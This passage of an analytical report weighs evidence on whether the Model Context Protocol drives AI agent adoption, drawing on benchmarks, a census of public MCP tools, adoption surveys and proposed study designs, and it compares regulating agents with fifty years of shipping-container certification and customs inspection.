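Tests of online shopping show a clearer gain from giving agents structured data. Steiner, Peeters and Bizer (2025), in *MCP vs RAG vs NLWeb vs HTML*, built four simulated shops and gave agents 91 tasks, such as finding the cheapest offer for a product or completing a purchase. They averaged the results over four 2025 models. Agents that browsed the shops' web pages completed 57% of the tasks, at a cost of $0.52 and nearly five minutes per task. Agents that used MCP completed 62%, at $0.27 and about one minute per task.

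In the MCP version, every shop had its own tools, field names and response format, as MCP allows. Another version used NLWeb, an interface built on MCP that lets agents question every shop in ordinary language and has all shops describe their products with the same vocabulary. NLWeb nearly halved token use and cut the cost to $0.10, but the completion rate rose only to 64%. It cut token use by more than 80% for Claude Sonnet 4 but by only about 6% for GPT-5 mini. Of all these experiments, this one comes closest to measuring how much a shared vocabulary helps agents that already have a working connection, though the vocabulary was not the only change.

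The most successful agents searched an index that the researchers had built by copying the shops' web pages in advance, which required no agreement among the shops. These agents completed 68% of the tasks at $0.10 each, but still needed purpose-built functions for purchases. Web pages also worked better than MCP in one case, with GPT-4.1 completing every purchasing task through web pages but only 73% through MCP.

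An earlier study by Song and colleagues also favoured structured access. *Internal APIs Are All You Need* (2026) reports that in that study, agents that could both browse and call APIs outperformed browsing-only agents by over 24% on a set of web tasks.

Agents sometimes have to operate a website to complete a task. *HyWe* (2026) compares agents that operated websites with agents that searched for the answer, using one task from each of 100 web domains. Both approaches solved the same 44 tasks, search alone solved another 16, and operating the site alone solved another 18. On the tasks that both solved, operating the site typically took nine times as many tokens as searching. Some answers appeared only after the agent had used the page's controls, so search could not find them.

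### The cost of describing every tool

MCP has a running cost of its own, because many agent programs send the model every tool's description with every request. The total is:

tokens = requests × tools × average length of a description

*Tool Attention Is All You Need* (2026) describes a hypothetical company with 120 tools, whose descriptions average 395 tokens each, and a conversation of 30 requests. The descriptions alone take about 1.42 million tokens over the conversation. Providers charge much less for text they have recently processed. At the 90% discount that Alier Forment and colleagues use in one calculation, the descriptions would cost about as much as 185,000 full-price tokens.

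Saha, Wang and Manoharan (2026) report in *Hybrid Semantic Tool Discovery for Enterprise MCP Gateway* that descriptions of PayPal's roughly 2,000 tools took up 140,200 tokens. Each description averaged only about 70 tokens, but together they filled 70% of the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. PayPal now shows the model just two tools, one that searches the catalogue and one that runs whatever the search finds, and their descriptions take about 1,300 tokens.

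Long tool lists may also make agents less accurate. When Jia and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro all 158 tools instead of only those for the application in use, its success rate fell from 20.5% to 15.5%. But putting the tools in random order raised it to 22.7%, so part of the five-point drop may be due to chance.

PayPal made its change without altering the protocol or its users' software, so long tool lists are unlikely to hold back adoption for long.

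### Whether capable agents need a standard

The main objection to the trigger claim is that a capable agent can connect to almost anything without a standard interface. Marro and Torr develop this argument in detail. They begin by arguing that companies' systems stay disconnected because connections are expensive to build and maintain, and because a company with many users may prefer to make it hard for them to leave.

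Marro and Torr argue that language models weaken both. A model can work out that one company's "zip" is another's "postal_code" and write reusable code to translate between them, so the cost of connecting two systems falls close to zero. If a company offers no API or refuses access to it, an agent can use the website the company keeps open for human customers. Marro and Torr conclude that cheap connections between services are coming whether or not companies cooperate. If so, a standard removes an obstacle that would soon have disappeared without it.

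The results from Bechard and colleagues' terminal agents fit this prediction well. The agents had no prepared tools, and access to official documentation made little difference overall. Opus completed 78.7% of tasks without it and 79.2% with it. In a separate test, an agent could keep notes between tasks. It wrote 38 files, mostly recording field names, valid values and mistakes to avoid. On ServiceNow, these notes reduced the average cost per task from $0.78 to $0.44 and raised the success rate by 3.4 percentage points. On GitLab, which was already familiar to the model, costs rose slightly.

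Weaker models still depend more on ready-made tools. When the much smaller Gemma-4-31B replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro, the success rate of browser agents fell from 68.9% to 25.0%, while that of agents with ready-made tools fell only from 37.1% to 23.4%. This suggests that such tools matter less as models improve, although the stronger model's 37.1% was low partly because some tools were missing.

Agents that can do without MCP may still need older web standards. The terminal agents worked because the three platforms already had APIs, which follow those standards. Websites can also resist agents. Cloudflare, a company that protects websites, sends suspected AI crawlers through decoy pages of nonsense. Marro and Torr add that a small change to a page can break an agent's connection, and that companies that escape dependence on one platform may come to depend on the supplier of their agents instead.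 They think agents make standards less necessary for exchanging data, but they still want open protocols for identifying agents, granting permissions and delegating tasks, and they name MCP and A2A as early examples.

Iker Echave is head of standards at the Digital Container Shipping Association, which publishes data standards for shipping. In *Standards in the age of AI*, he accepts that models can read emails, scanned documents and unfamiliar formats. But he argues that because shipping companies exchange the same kinds of information repeatedly, they should agree once on what an arrival time or a status code means, so that no model has to work it out again for each shipment. He thinks demonstrations mislead people because they involve few transactions and someone is nearby to catch mistakes. He also says employees know which email to trust and which field is usually wrong, while an agent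 starts without that knowledge.

Echave's employer promotes the standards he defends, and he gives no measurements. Steiner and colleagues' results support part of his case, since a shared vocabulary roughly halved token use. But they found little difference in completion rates, which is only weak support for his claim about reliability. He also says little about whether an agent could translate a format once and save the code.

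### One hundred thousand bookings

A worked example shows how much that possibility matters. Suppose a freight company books 100,000 shipments a year with 20 carriers. Its yearly cost is:

bookings × (model cost + error rate × cost of fixing an error) + cost of connections

The model costs of $0.52, $0.27 and $0.10 come from Steiner and colleagues' shopping tasks and are assumed to apply to freight. The error rates in the table, the $25 to fix each error, and the $300 a year per carrier to write and maintain a connection are also assumptions. Bookings through the company's own saved connections are assumed to have the same cost and error rate as bookings through an agreed format.

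| How the agent books | Model cost per booking | Error rate (assumed) | Cost of connections (assumed) | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operates each carrier's website | $0.52 | 2% | $0 | $102,000 |
| Interprets each carrier's own format every time | $0.27 | 1% | $0 | $52,000 |
| Writes a connection to each carrier and reuses it | $0.10 | 0.5% | $6,000 | $28,500 |
| Uses a format that all carriers share | $0.10 | 0.5% | $0 | $22,500 |

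The shared format saves $79,500 a year compared with operating websites, as Echave would expect, but only $6,000, or six cents a booking, compared with saved connections. Even the $6,000 doesn't account for what the carriers spend on adopting the format. On these numbers, a large company with good agents has little reason to wait for a standard.

A small company with 1,000 bookings spread over the same 20 carriers would pay $6,225 a year for saved connections, $1,020 for operating websites and $225 for the shared format. It has too few bookings to justify writing its own connections, so it gains more from the standard, relative to its costs, than a larger company does. But compared with operating websites, the standard would save it less than $800 a year, which is unlikely to determine whether it uses agents at all.

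As models get cheaper, the cost of errors matters more than the cost of tokens. Making 100,000 bookings would cost $55,200 by operating websites and $13,500 through the shared format if model prices fell by 90%. The assumed difference in errors would account for about 90% of that gap. If 1% of bookings through saved connections went wrong instead of 0.5%, the shared format's advantage over them would grow from $6,000 to $18,500. The case for a standard therefore rests mostly on reliability over thousands of repeated transactions, which none of these experiments measured.

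### What a benchmark leaves out

A benchmark can measure how often an agent succeeds at a task and what each attempt costs, but not how quickly companies adopt agents, partly because the researchers do much of the deployment work before the test begins. Jia and colleagues had already built and checked their tools, and Bechard and colleagues had installed the MCP servers and supplied the passwords. The results therefore leave out the effort that a standard is supposed to save, and they cannot be used to estimate f, the share of deployment effort that goes into connections.

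The tasks are also easier than much real work. Bechard and colleagues note that most involved a single system and needed only a few API calls. Even so, Opus failed about one task in five whether it used a browser, a terminal or the general API tool. A company that finds this failure rate unacceptable would have the same reason not to deploy the agent, whichever of the three it used.

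## What agents in use show about adoption

Evidence on how quickly companies take up agents has to come from agents in use. MCP has made one kind of evidence easy to collect, because developers publish many MCP servers openly. Researchers can count these servers, read what their tools do and see how often people install them.

### A census of public tools

For *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026), of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the University of Oxford, collected 177,436 tools from MCP servers published between November 2024 and February 2026. Stein found 73,338 candidate servers by searching Smithery, a commercial registry, and GitHub, where projects had to mention "mcp server" and have at least one star (a user bookmark). Stein removed duplicates and used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to discard documentation, unrelated code and servers without clearly described tools,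 which left 19,388 servers. The 70,000 "potential" servers that Bucknall and colleagues compared with the early internet's hosts probably come from the count of 73,338 candidates. If so, about three-quarters of them were duplicates or were discarded by the model.

The model then sorted the tools in three ways. It labelled each one as perception (reading data), reasoning (analysing it) or action (changing something outside the agent, such as a file or a bank balance). It classified each server as giving access to a limited environment, such as one company's API, or an open one, such as a web browser. It also matched each tool to one of 18,796 work tasks in O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. The list was too long to process at once, so the model first picked one of 12 broad domains, then a group of tasks within it, then a single task.

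To check the model's labels, people with graduate degrees in machine learning classified samples without seeing the model's answers. They agreed with the model on 78% of task domains, 81% of the perception, reasoning and action labels, and 72% of the judgements about whether an environment was open or limited. The 78% figure is weaker evidence of accuracy than it suggests, because always guessing "software" would often be right.

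| | Early figure | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Published tools | 4,888 (January 2025) | about 177,000 |
| Monthly server downloads | 80,000 (January 2025) | 14 million |
| Action tools' share of downloads | 27% (November 2024) | 65% |
| Share of new servers made with AI help | 6% (January 2025) | 62% |
| Servers with payment tools | 47 (January 2025) | 1,578 |

Software development and other IT work accounted for 67% of the tools and 90% of server downloads. Business management, finance and customer service came second, with 18% of the tools and about 5% of downloads. Most action tools supported occupations whose decisions were moderately consequential, as rated by workers in an O*NET survey. Finance was the exception, with more action tools in high-stakes occupations than expected from the general pattern. Even in high-stakes occupations, the tools usually handled the less risky tasks.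 Medical tools, for example, processed images but did not authorise prescriptions.

### What a download counts

Stein had download figures for only 3,854 of the servers, which offered 42,498 tools. The figures came from npm and PyPI, the main public libraries of code for the JavaScript and Python programming languages. Downloads show how often a server is installed, but not how often it is used. One person might install a calendar server once and call it a thousand times, while an automated testing system might install the same server a thousand times and never call it.

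The download figures also leave out some kinds of use entirely. People download nothing when they switch on a ready-made connector in Claude's web application, or when their agents call a server that a company hosts remotely. Servers that a company writes for its own staff never appear in a public library. According to *The Complete Guide to Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025), an online guide updated monthly, the payments company Block has built more than 60 internal servers. Stein suggests that the downloads may mostly show which tools developers are trying out, not which ones companies rely on.

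Other measures of AI use give software a much smaller share. Stein compares several of them, using a standard classification of occupations.

| What the figure measures | Share in computing and mathematics |
|---|---|
| Downloads of MCP tools, November 2024 to February 2026 | 92% |
| Published MCP tools | 66% |
| Text processed through OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, May to November 2025 | 58% |
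| Use of Claude by other companies' software, November 2025 | 52% |
| Conversations on claude.ai, November 2025 | 36% |
| Queries to Perplexity's Comet browser agent, July to October 2025 | 30% |
| Jobs worldwide | 2% |

Programmers are overrepresented in all of these figures, relative to their share of jobs. But the range from 30% to 92% suggests that the download figures understate how much other people use agents.

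The rise in action tools also needs careful interpretation. Stein had no record of individual calls and counted each installation as one use of every tool on the server. If 100 people install a browser server with 20 tools for clicking and typing and five for reading pages, this method counts 2,000 action uses and 500 perception uses, even if all 100 people only read pages. Thirteen servers also made up 79% of the npm downloads, so the popularity of one browser server can change the overall share substantially. The jump from 27% to 65% therefore shows that people increasingly install servers that can act, especially ones that control a browser or a computer, but it doesn't measure how often agents use that ability.

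The 62% figure for AI help is probably too low, and its rise may be overstated. Stein looked for traces in each project's history, such as an automatic note naming a coding agent as co-author. Developers who used a coding agent usually left such a trace, but those who copied code from a chat window did not. Some of the increase may therefore come from developers switching from chat windows to coding agents, without any change in how much AI helped them.

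### Watching for agent payments

Stein's project included a trial for Britain's financial authorities, part of a continuing collaboration between AISI and the Bank of England. The trial tested what a regulator could learn about agent payments from public tools alone. The model placed each server with payment functions on a four-level scale. Servers at the lowest level only display invoices or past payments. Those at the second level create a payment request, and those at the third pay through a company such as Stripe. Servers at the highest level move the money directly, as cryptocurrency wallets can.

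The number of servers with payment tools grew about 34-fold between January 2025 and February 2026, roughly in line with the 36-fold growth in public tools of all kinds. The type of payment may matter more than the number of servers. *How are AI Agents used?*, the UK AI Security Institute's summary of the study, notes that the payment tools are concentrated in cryptocurrency, where transfers may be impossible to reverse.

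The method's main advantage is speed. A server for the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase appeared on GitHub in January 2025 and an official one in April, and the company announced a wallet for agents on its website in mid-2025. Such wallets had not yet appeared in surveys of regulated companies. The method also requires no permission, since the tools are public. Stein recommends using it for early scanning, then turning to interviews and usage data once a regulator knows what to ask about.

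The number of public servers with payment tools does not show whether anyone has used them to pay for anything. Well over a thousand such servers existed by 1 April 2026, when the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee judged that firms had not yet deployed agents in ways that pose systemic risk (Insurance Journal, 2026). Both findings can be true, because a published tool may have no users and the riskiest systems are likely to be private. The Bank therefore plans to combine regular surveys of firms with intelligence from supervisors and the market, according to its *Financial Stability in Focus*.

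Payments can also bypass MCP. *Agentic commerce and the battleground for new payments infrastructure* (2026), a post on the Bank of England staff blog Bank Underground, describes separate protocols, such as the Agentic Commerce Protocol, that govern how agents use online checkouts. An agent with a browser tool can also pay on an ordinary website, and Stein's method would list that tool as a browser. Stein accepts that the method cannot classify what agents do with general-purpose tools, whose share of downloads rose from 41% to 50%. The method would stop working altogether if agents wrote their own tools as they needed them. For the chokepoint claim, this means the public part of the interface gives regulators an early warning but does not show them the payments themselves.

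### Growth since February 2026

Downloads of MCP's software development kits (SDKs), the packages developers use to build clients and servers, have increased several-fold. Anthropic reported more than 97 million a month in December 2025. The Complete Guide counted about 656 million in the 30 days to mid-November 2026 and publishes its queries so others can reproduce the figures.

Official download figures for the Model Context Protocol (MCP) development kits are inconsistent. On 28 July 2026, Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) gave a monthly total of over 400 million, while the MCP project gave close to half a billion. A slide by Jones, in *MCP is Growing Up*, dates the figure of 97 million to March 2026, but by then the TypeScript kit alone had 142 million downloads a month, according to the series *The Complete Guide to Model Context Protocol (MCP)*. The series also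 reports that downloads of the Python kit fell by 30% between August and September 2026, while those of the TypeScript kit rose by 7%. A large automated system probably changed how it fetches the Python package, since agents are unlikely to have abandoned Python for a month.

Server counts have similar problems. The official MCP registry listed 49,562 records on 24 October 2026. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision*, drew a random sample of 1,000 entries with a remote address. That day, 626 of the servers gave a usable response without a login, 292 asked for a login, and 40 could not be reached. A month later, 119 could not be reached. Servers that ask for a login may well be in use, since a server that holds customers' data ought to require one. But the unreachable share of the sample rose by about 8 percentage points in a month, so the registry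 contains many servers that nobody depends on.

By late November, four months after the new version of MCP was released, only 149 of the 1,000 servers showed signs of supporting it. Wang and colleagues found that only 27 of 422 servers that had supported just the old version in October added the new one during the month, and 16 of those 27 shared an internet domain. A regulator that wanted a new field in MCP messages could expect to wait a long time for servers to support it.

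The number of software projects that people have put some work into is a steadier measure of adoption. In *A Two-Dimensional Study of the Model Context Protocol*, Chidambaram, Dalle Lucca Tosi and Cabot (2026) found almost 149,000 MCP-related projects on GitHub. They kept the 33,319 that met basic conditions and had at least three stars, three contributors or 50 recorded changes. New projects came in two waves, one from February to April 2025 and a larger one that began in January 2026 and peaked at 4,026 new projects in March. The second wave accounts for half of all the projects.

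Many of these projects give agents access to a service that programs could already use. Chidambaram and colleagues cite an analysis by Mastouri and colleagues of 116 official MCP servers, 89% of which relied wholly or partly on an existing API. The typical server offered only 19% of the API's operations. This limited coverage is consistent with the poor results of the ready-made tools in the ServiceNow experiments.

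AI laboratories' reports come closer to measuring what people do with agents. In February 2026, coding was still the largest use of Claude, at 35%, and was moving from the chat application to the interface for other software, according to The Decoder. The ten most common tasks made up 19% of conversations, down from 24% three months earlier, so use was spreading to other work. In its June report on Claude's economic effects, Anthropic (2026) wrote that sessions increasingly consist of long tasks that the model carries out as an agent. To get a blog post, the median user went back and forth with Claude 13 times in the chat and office applications, but gave one instruction in Claude Code, the company's coding agent.

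Anthropic also surveyed Claude users, and nearly six in ten of the roughly 9,700 respondents expected AI to be able to do a larger share of their work within a year. The respondents used Claude regularly, and about 30% worked in computing or mathematics, so their answers are weak evidence about companies that have not yet tried agents.

### What companies say holds them back

If connections are the main obstacle to deploying agents, a standard could speed up adoption a great deal. Most surveys on whether they are come from companies that sell something to the people they survey, or are reported second-hand, so they are more useful for suggesting what to investigate than for measuring it.

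Two sources rank integration as the most common barrier to adopting agents. AlgeriaTech, a technology news site, puts system integration at 46% in 2026, followed by data quality at 42% and security and compliance at 40%. AI Tech Publishing's *The Real Barriers to Deploying AI Agents* describes a survey by MMC, a venture capital firm, of more than 30 founders of agent companies and 40 corporate users. Of those surveyed, 60% named workflow integration and the way people work with agents, 50% named employees' resistance, and 50% named privacy and security.

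Other surveys found different main problems. DesignRush's *42% of Enterprises Say They're AI Ready, but Agents Hit Dead Ends* summarises a Deloitte survey of 3,235 business leaders, in which workers' lack of skills was the largest barrier and 84% of companies had not redesigned jobs around AI. The University of Georgia's *Three in four large enterprises have rolled back AI agents* reports on a survey of 2,527 decision-makers by Sinch, which sells messaging services. In that survey, 74% said their company had withdrawn an agent that dealt with customers. The most common reason was exposure of customers' data, followed by false statements or damage to the brand. The share was 81% among companies with the most developed rules for governing AI, perhaps because those companies notice more problems.

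The order of the first two barriers seems to depend on whether a company has launched an agent. Companies trying to launch one complain most about integration, while those that already have worry most about leaks. The ranking of the remaining barriers is partly guesswork.

| Barrier | Evidence | How much a shared interface could help |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Integration | First in two surveys (46% and 60%) | A lot with connections, little with workflows |
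| 2. Security and privacy | 40% and 50%; main reason for withdrawing agents | Somewhat, through common rules for access |
| 3. Reorganisation and skills | Skills first in Deloitte's survey; staff resistance 50% | Very little |
| 4. Reliability | Second reason for withdrawing agents | Somewhat, through stricter formats |
| 5. Data quality | 42% in one survey | Very little |
| 6. Legal risk | Counted only as part of "security and compliance" | Very little |

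Reliability might be a bigger obstacle to adoption than integration. Stein cites a survey by Pan and colleagues in which 68% of those deploying agents typically allowed at most ten steps before a person stepped in. *Agentic AI Infrastructure in Practice* lists integration as one of many hurdles, along with false output, complex workflows that are hard to debug, and uncertain returns on the cost of large models.

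These percentages do not measure how much of the deployment effort goes into connections. Every company in a survey could name integration as an obstacle while devoting only a tenth of its effort to it. "Integration" also includes work that a message format does not address, such as deciding which employee approves a refund. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) project found that authorisation takes up most of the integration time even for developers who work with MCP directly. Authorisation means establishing who an agent acts for and what it may do, which a company would have to settle under any format.

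It is also unclear why integration still topped some lists of problems in 2026, well after MCP became common. The standard may have done little to help, or it may have solved the easy part, so that companies complaining about integration now mean old databases and awkward procedures. A survey that asked the same companies the same question in 2024 and 2026 would help show which explanation is right.

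### Better models or a better interface

None of these figures shows that MCP caused companies to use agents more. Better models alone could have produced the same record. A model that can finish a long task makes an agent worth deploying, and once many companies have agents, a parcel carrier has a reason to write a server for them. If most new servers are now written with AI help, their number would also rise as models improve, even if no company cared which format it used. On this explanation, MCP spread because agents became useful, and any reasonable protocol in its position would have spread too.

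The timing of adoption does not show whether better models or the standard drove it. Monthly downloads of the TypeScript kit rose from 72 million to 142 million between February and March 2026. Anthropic (2026) had released Claude Opus 4.6 in early February, which supports the first explanation. But MCP had also moved to the Agentic AI Foundation in December and gained an extension for interactive applications in January, which supports the second. Chidambaram and colleagues mention both of those events in discussing their second wave of projects, but decline to infer a cause. An earlier jump, from 4 million downloads in April 2025 to 21 million in May, coincided with news that the code editor VS Code would support MCP, but this increase may show only that more developers tried the protocol.

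Anthropic's June report contains evidence that the product around a model also affects how much people delegate to it. The report rated how much each session left to Claude's judgement, on a scale from 1 to 5. Sessions in Claude Code scored 0.37 points higher than those in the chat and office applications. Part of the reason is that Claude Code users choose stronger models, but a gap of 0.26 points remained when both groups used a Sonnet model. However, the product includes more than its MCP connections, and people may open Claude Code because they already have work to hand over.

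### How a study could separate them

A better test would use the fact that a new model reaches every program at about the same time, while standard connectors reach them one by one. Researchers could collect monthly records from, say, 50 business programs that gained official MCP servers at different dates, and estimate:

agents' share of the work = the program's usual level + effect of the month + β × (MCP server available)

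The month effect absorbs anything that helps agents equally in all the programs, including better models, so β measures only the change that came with the server. Suppose agents do 4% of the work in each of two accounting programs in March, and only the first gains a server in April. By July, agents do 10% of the work in the first and 8% in the second. A before-and-after comparison of the first program would attribute its six-point increase to the server, but the share rose four points in the second program without one, so four of the six points would have come anyway.

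The researchers would have to count everything agents do in a program, whether through MCP, the program's older API or the screen. Otherwise a company that moved its existing agent from the API to MCP would look like a new adopter. They should also compare each program that gains an MCP server with programs that still lack one, because agent use in programs that gained one earlier may still be changing as a result.

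Software companies probably add servers when they see demand from agents growing, which would make β too large. The same problem weakened the estimates for container ports. Checking whether agent use was rising faster before the server arrived would detect some of these cases. A new model might also help more in some programs than in others. One that is much better at reading screens would help most in programs without a server, which would make β too small.

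Researchers with access to both companies' records could run a smaller version of the test on Google Calendar. An unofficial MCP server appeared in December 2024, but Stein notes that Anthropic added a ready-made calendar tool to Claude in April 2025 and OpenAI added one to ChatGPT only in August. For about four months, only Claude users had a ready-made tool. Researchers could compare the growth of calendar tasks in the two assistants, then subtract the difference in growth for a task whose tools had not changed. This would remove the effect of one company having released a better model.

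That comparison would measure the value of having a connector, which may differ from the value of a standard, since either company could have built its calendar tool in a private format. A standard might matter mainly because it makes connectors easier to build, so more programs get one sooner. Its effect would then be the gain from each connector multiplied by the number of programs that would otherwise not have had one, and a study would need to estimate both.

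A recent change to MCP could also help test whether authorisation has been slowing adoption. An extension that the MCP project declared stable on 18 June 2026 lets a company control agents' access through its existing login system, and the login supplier Okta has adopted it. Most companies chose their login supplier long before they thought about agents, so their choice should have little to do with how much they want agents. If agent use then rose faster among Okta's customers than among customers of suppliers that adopted the extension later, that would be good evidence that authorisation had been slowing adoption.

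The cleanest evidence would come from an experiment run by a software company. For six months, the company could switch on its MCP server for a randomly chosen half of its business customers and leave the other half with the API and the website. If a new model came out during that time, the company could also see whether the server's advantage grew, because better agents make more use of tools, or shrank, because better agents no longer need them.

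## Containers as a point of certification and inspection

Governments have regulated shipping containers for about fifty years, so the container is also a precedent for the chokepoint claim. They have found it fairly easy to certify the box but much harder to find out what is inside.

### A safety plate that other countries accept

In 1967 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, began to study the safety of container transport. A conference adopted the resulting treaty, the Convention for Safe Containers, on 2 December 1972, and it came into force on 6 September 1977. According to IMO's *International Convention for Safe Containers (CSC)*, the treaty was meant to protect people who handle containers and to stop countries from writing conflicting safety rules.

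A government that has joined the convention, or an organisation acting for it, approves containers that pass strength tests for sea and land transport. It then authorises the manufacturer to attach a safety approval plate showing the technical data. Other member countries should accept the plate without repeating the tests, a principle IMO calls the cornerstone of the convention. The owner must maintain the container and have it examined periodically.

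The convention covers only containers above a minimum size that have corner fittings. Its definition of a container therefore relies on a feature of the shipping industry's own standard. The port security law in the U.S. Code takes its definition of "container" from the convention.

A law on AI agents could define its scope in the same way, for instance as every tool call sent through MCP, but it may be easier to evade. An owner who removed a container's corner fittings to escape the rules would have a box that ordinary port equipment could not lift, whereas an agent that stops using MCP may lose very little, as the ServiceNow experiments showed.

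Governments also had to keep the plates accurate. IMO's *1972 Convention for Safe Containers (CSC 1972)* describes amendments agreed in 1991 to prevent misleading weight markings and ensure that owners removed plates that were no longer valid. Rules in force since 2012 set out how officers should check a container's structure and when they should stop it from travelling. Owners can wait up to 30 months between examinations, which is reasonable for a steel box, but a developer can rewrite a tool on an MCP server the day after it passes a test. A certificate for software would therefore need much more frequent checks or would have to apply to one exact version.

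### What customs officers learn before a ship is loaded

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American officials feared that terrorists would hide a nuclear weapon in a container. A safety plate did not address that threat, so US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) began collecting information about cargo before it left for the United States.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes this system in *Maritime Cargo Security* (2025). A 2002 law requires electronic cargo information 24 hours before loading at a foreign port. Since 2009 importers have also had to submit details such as the country of origin. Carriers must send a stow plan showing each container's position on the ship, and status messages recording events such as loading and unloading. CBP requires status messages only from carriers that already collect them in their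 own tracking systems, so the rule adds little work.

Officers can check several records against one another. A stow plan can reveal a container missing from the ship's manifest, the carrier's list of cargo. Coast Guard staff at the national targeting centre told GAO they often find such containers. An investigator could do the same with agents by comparing the host's log with the server's, since a call missing from one might appear in the other.

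CBP's software gives each shipment a risk score by applying weighted rules to these records and to intelligence, and updates the score as new information arrives. It automatically puts high-risk shipments on hold. Grover (2016), a GAO director, told Congress in *Maritime Security* that about 11.6 million container shipments arrived each year from 2009 to 2013, and that the software rated fewer than 1% as high-risk. Officers examined the vast majority of these high-risk shipments. They could waive an examination, for example if a shipper turned out not to be the person on a terrorist watch list, but GAO found that they applied the criteria for waivers inconsistently.

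Officers can also ask for an examination before loading. The Container Security Initiative, which began in 2002, covers 61 foreign ports that ship 72% of US-bound cargo by volume. GAO's *Maritime Cargo Security* (2022) reports that officers handled 25 of these ports remotely. CBP cannot force a foreign government to scan or open a container. But CBP controls entry to the American market, so if the government refuses, it can order the carrier not to load the container, or it can examine the container on arrival.

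The voluntary Customs Trade Partnership Against Terrorism offers fewer examinations to companies that meet security standards and let US Customs and Border Protection verify their practices. GAO's *Supply Chain Security* (2026) reports almost 11,000 members, which accounted for over 51% of American imports by value in 2023. Between 2020 and 2024, 480 members were involved in about 2,200 security incidents, about 1% of the total.

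That 1% probably makes the members look safer than they are, because CBP finds fewer problems in cargo it examines less often. Its data also left out incidents that members themselves reported. CBP took no action against one member after an incident in 2021, and the company was involved in dozens more before CBP suspended it two years later. A regulator that promised certified agents lighter checks would likewise collect less evidence about whether they deserved them.

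### The law that required scanning every container

In August 2007 Congress went beyond risk scores and required that, by July 2012, every US-bound container pass through a radiation detector and an X-ray or gamma-ray imaging machine before being loaded abroad. The detector picks up radiation, and the image can reveal shielding that blocks it. In 2008 the United States received 9.8 million containers from 611 foreign ports.

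CBP arranged trials at seven ports, and none scanned all of its US-bound containers. GAO's *Supply Chain Security* (2009) found average scanning rates of 54% to 86% at Qasim in Pakistan, Puerto Cortes in Honduras and Southampton in Britain, which together shipped 2.4% of US-bound containers. At Hong Kong and Busan, which shipped 16.6%, the averages were 3% to 5%. Singapore withdrew before scanning began, and Salalah in Oman postponed its trial indefinitely.

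The low scanning rates at the large ports mainly reflect how little scanning the ports were willing to accept, not how much the machines could have handled. Hong Kong allowed scanning at one of its nine terminals and Busan at one of its eight, and most of the containers scanned there were ones that CBP had already picked out as high-risk.

Scanning time was probably a smaller obstacle than the number of ports and the way containers moved through them. A scan took three to five minutes. At four minutes each, about 75 machines running without a break could scan 9.8 million containers a year. But the containers left from hundreds of ports, and many never passed through a gate where a machine could stand. At Singapore, 87% of US-bound containers arrived on one ship and left on another, as did 99% at Salalah. The trials also suffered from equipment breakdowns, poor images and concerns about the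 safety of the machines.

Foreign governments had little to gain from scanning. Hong Kong officials told GAO that it did not improve their own port's security. Britain withdrew its customs staff from the Southampton trial after six months because the work kept them from duties such as finding drugs. The European Commission warned that the European Union might demand scans of American exports in return.

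Congress had not said who should pay. In 2016 the Congressional Budget Office estimated the cost at $12 billion to $32 billion over ten years, according to Defense Daily's *CBO Estimates Costs Of 100 Percent Overseas Container Scanning*. At ten million containers a year, that is $120 to $320 per container.

The law allowed two-year extensions under certain conditions, and successive secretaries of homeland security used them. In 2012 Janet Napolitano cited harm to trade and a lack of space at foreign ports, as FreightWaves' *DHS waives deadline for 100% box scans* reported. In 2014 her successor, Jeh Johnson, called the department's ability to comply "highly improbable", according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Maritime cargo scanning mandate extended*. A third extension moved the deadline to July 2018, and Grover testified that the department still had no workable plan.

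The scanning requirement remains in the U.S. Code. An October 2018 law, reproduced by CustomsMobile, requires the department to invite proposals for better scanning technology at least every five years until it fully implements the requirement. By 2022 all but one of the trial ports had gone back to examining only selected containers, and CBP ran the last one remotely.

### How many containers officers examine now

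CBP distinguishes between screening, or reviewing data about a shipment, and scanning, or passing the container through a machine. In 2004 CBP objected to the claim that 95% of containers went uninspected, arguing in a statement carried by Marine Link's *The 5% Myth* (2004) that it reviewed information on 100% of cargo. Both figures could be right, because reviewing information about a container is different from inspecting it.

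| Check | Share of sea containers | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Review of shipping data | 100% | 2022 |
| Radiation detector at a US port | 99% | 2022 |
| X-ray or gamma-ray image | About 2% | Fiscal year 2024 |
| "Physical" inspection | 3–5% | 2026 |

The first two figures are CBP's, as reported by GAO. The third comes from the Congressional Research Service's *Non-Intrusive Inspection Equipment to Counter Illicit Drug Flows* (2025) and the last from FreightWaves' *Mid-term money-saver*. Officers are unlikely to open more containers than they scan, because they often use an image to decide whether to open one. The 3–5% figure therefore probably includes some imaging. On either figure, officers do not look inside the great majority of containers.

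The 99% figure shows that a universal check is possible. CBP achieved it with detectors that sound an alarm automatically at gates in the United States, though a detector there can find a bomb only after it has arrived. The 2007 law also required images, which a person had to interpret, and scans abroad, where CBP had no authority.

Trains fit the same pattern. CBP takes images of about 98% of rail cars entering the country, probably because they pass a fixed scanner one after another. Road vehicles have been harder to scan. A 2021 law required a plan for scanning all vehicles and trains at land borders by 2027, but a GAO official said 8% of passenger vehicles and 27% of commercial vehicles were scanned in 2024, according to Medill on the Hill's *Lawmakers push to expand border scanning technology* (2026). The Congressional Research Service gives lower figures.

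CBP still uses most of its large scanners on vehicles and shipments that officers have already selected, according to *Smarter Borders, Safer Nation* by Sabatino (2026), a senior CBP official. That approach depends heavily on what companies declare. HSToday's *Coast Guard and Partners Ramp Up Efforts Targeting Containers* reports that 60% of the shipments the Coast Guard examined in three warehouse checks at the port of New York and New Jersey broke rules on hazardous materials. Officers had used CBP's data to choose where to look, so the rate for all cargo is probably much lower, but the finding shows that paperwork can be a poor guide to contents.

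Opening more containers would be expensive. Importers pay for examinations, and one shipping firm told the Journal of Commerce (2026) that storage and other fees had reached roughly $8,000 to $12,000 per shipment during a recent increase in export checks.

Nobody knows how well the whole system works. GAO found in 2025 that the Department of Homeland Security had not fully assessed its approach to securing ships and cargo, partly because it lacked measurable goals. CBP's figures also do not show how many drug seizures resulted from scanning rather than from dogs or informants.

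### From a closed box to a tool call

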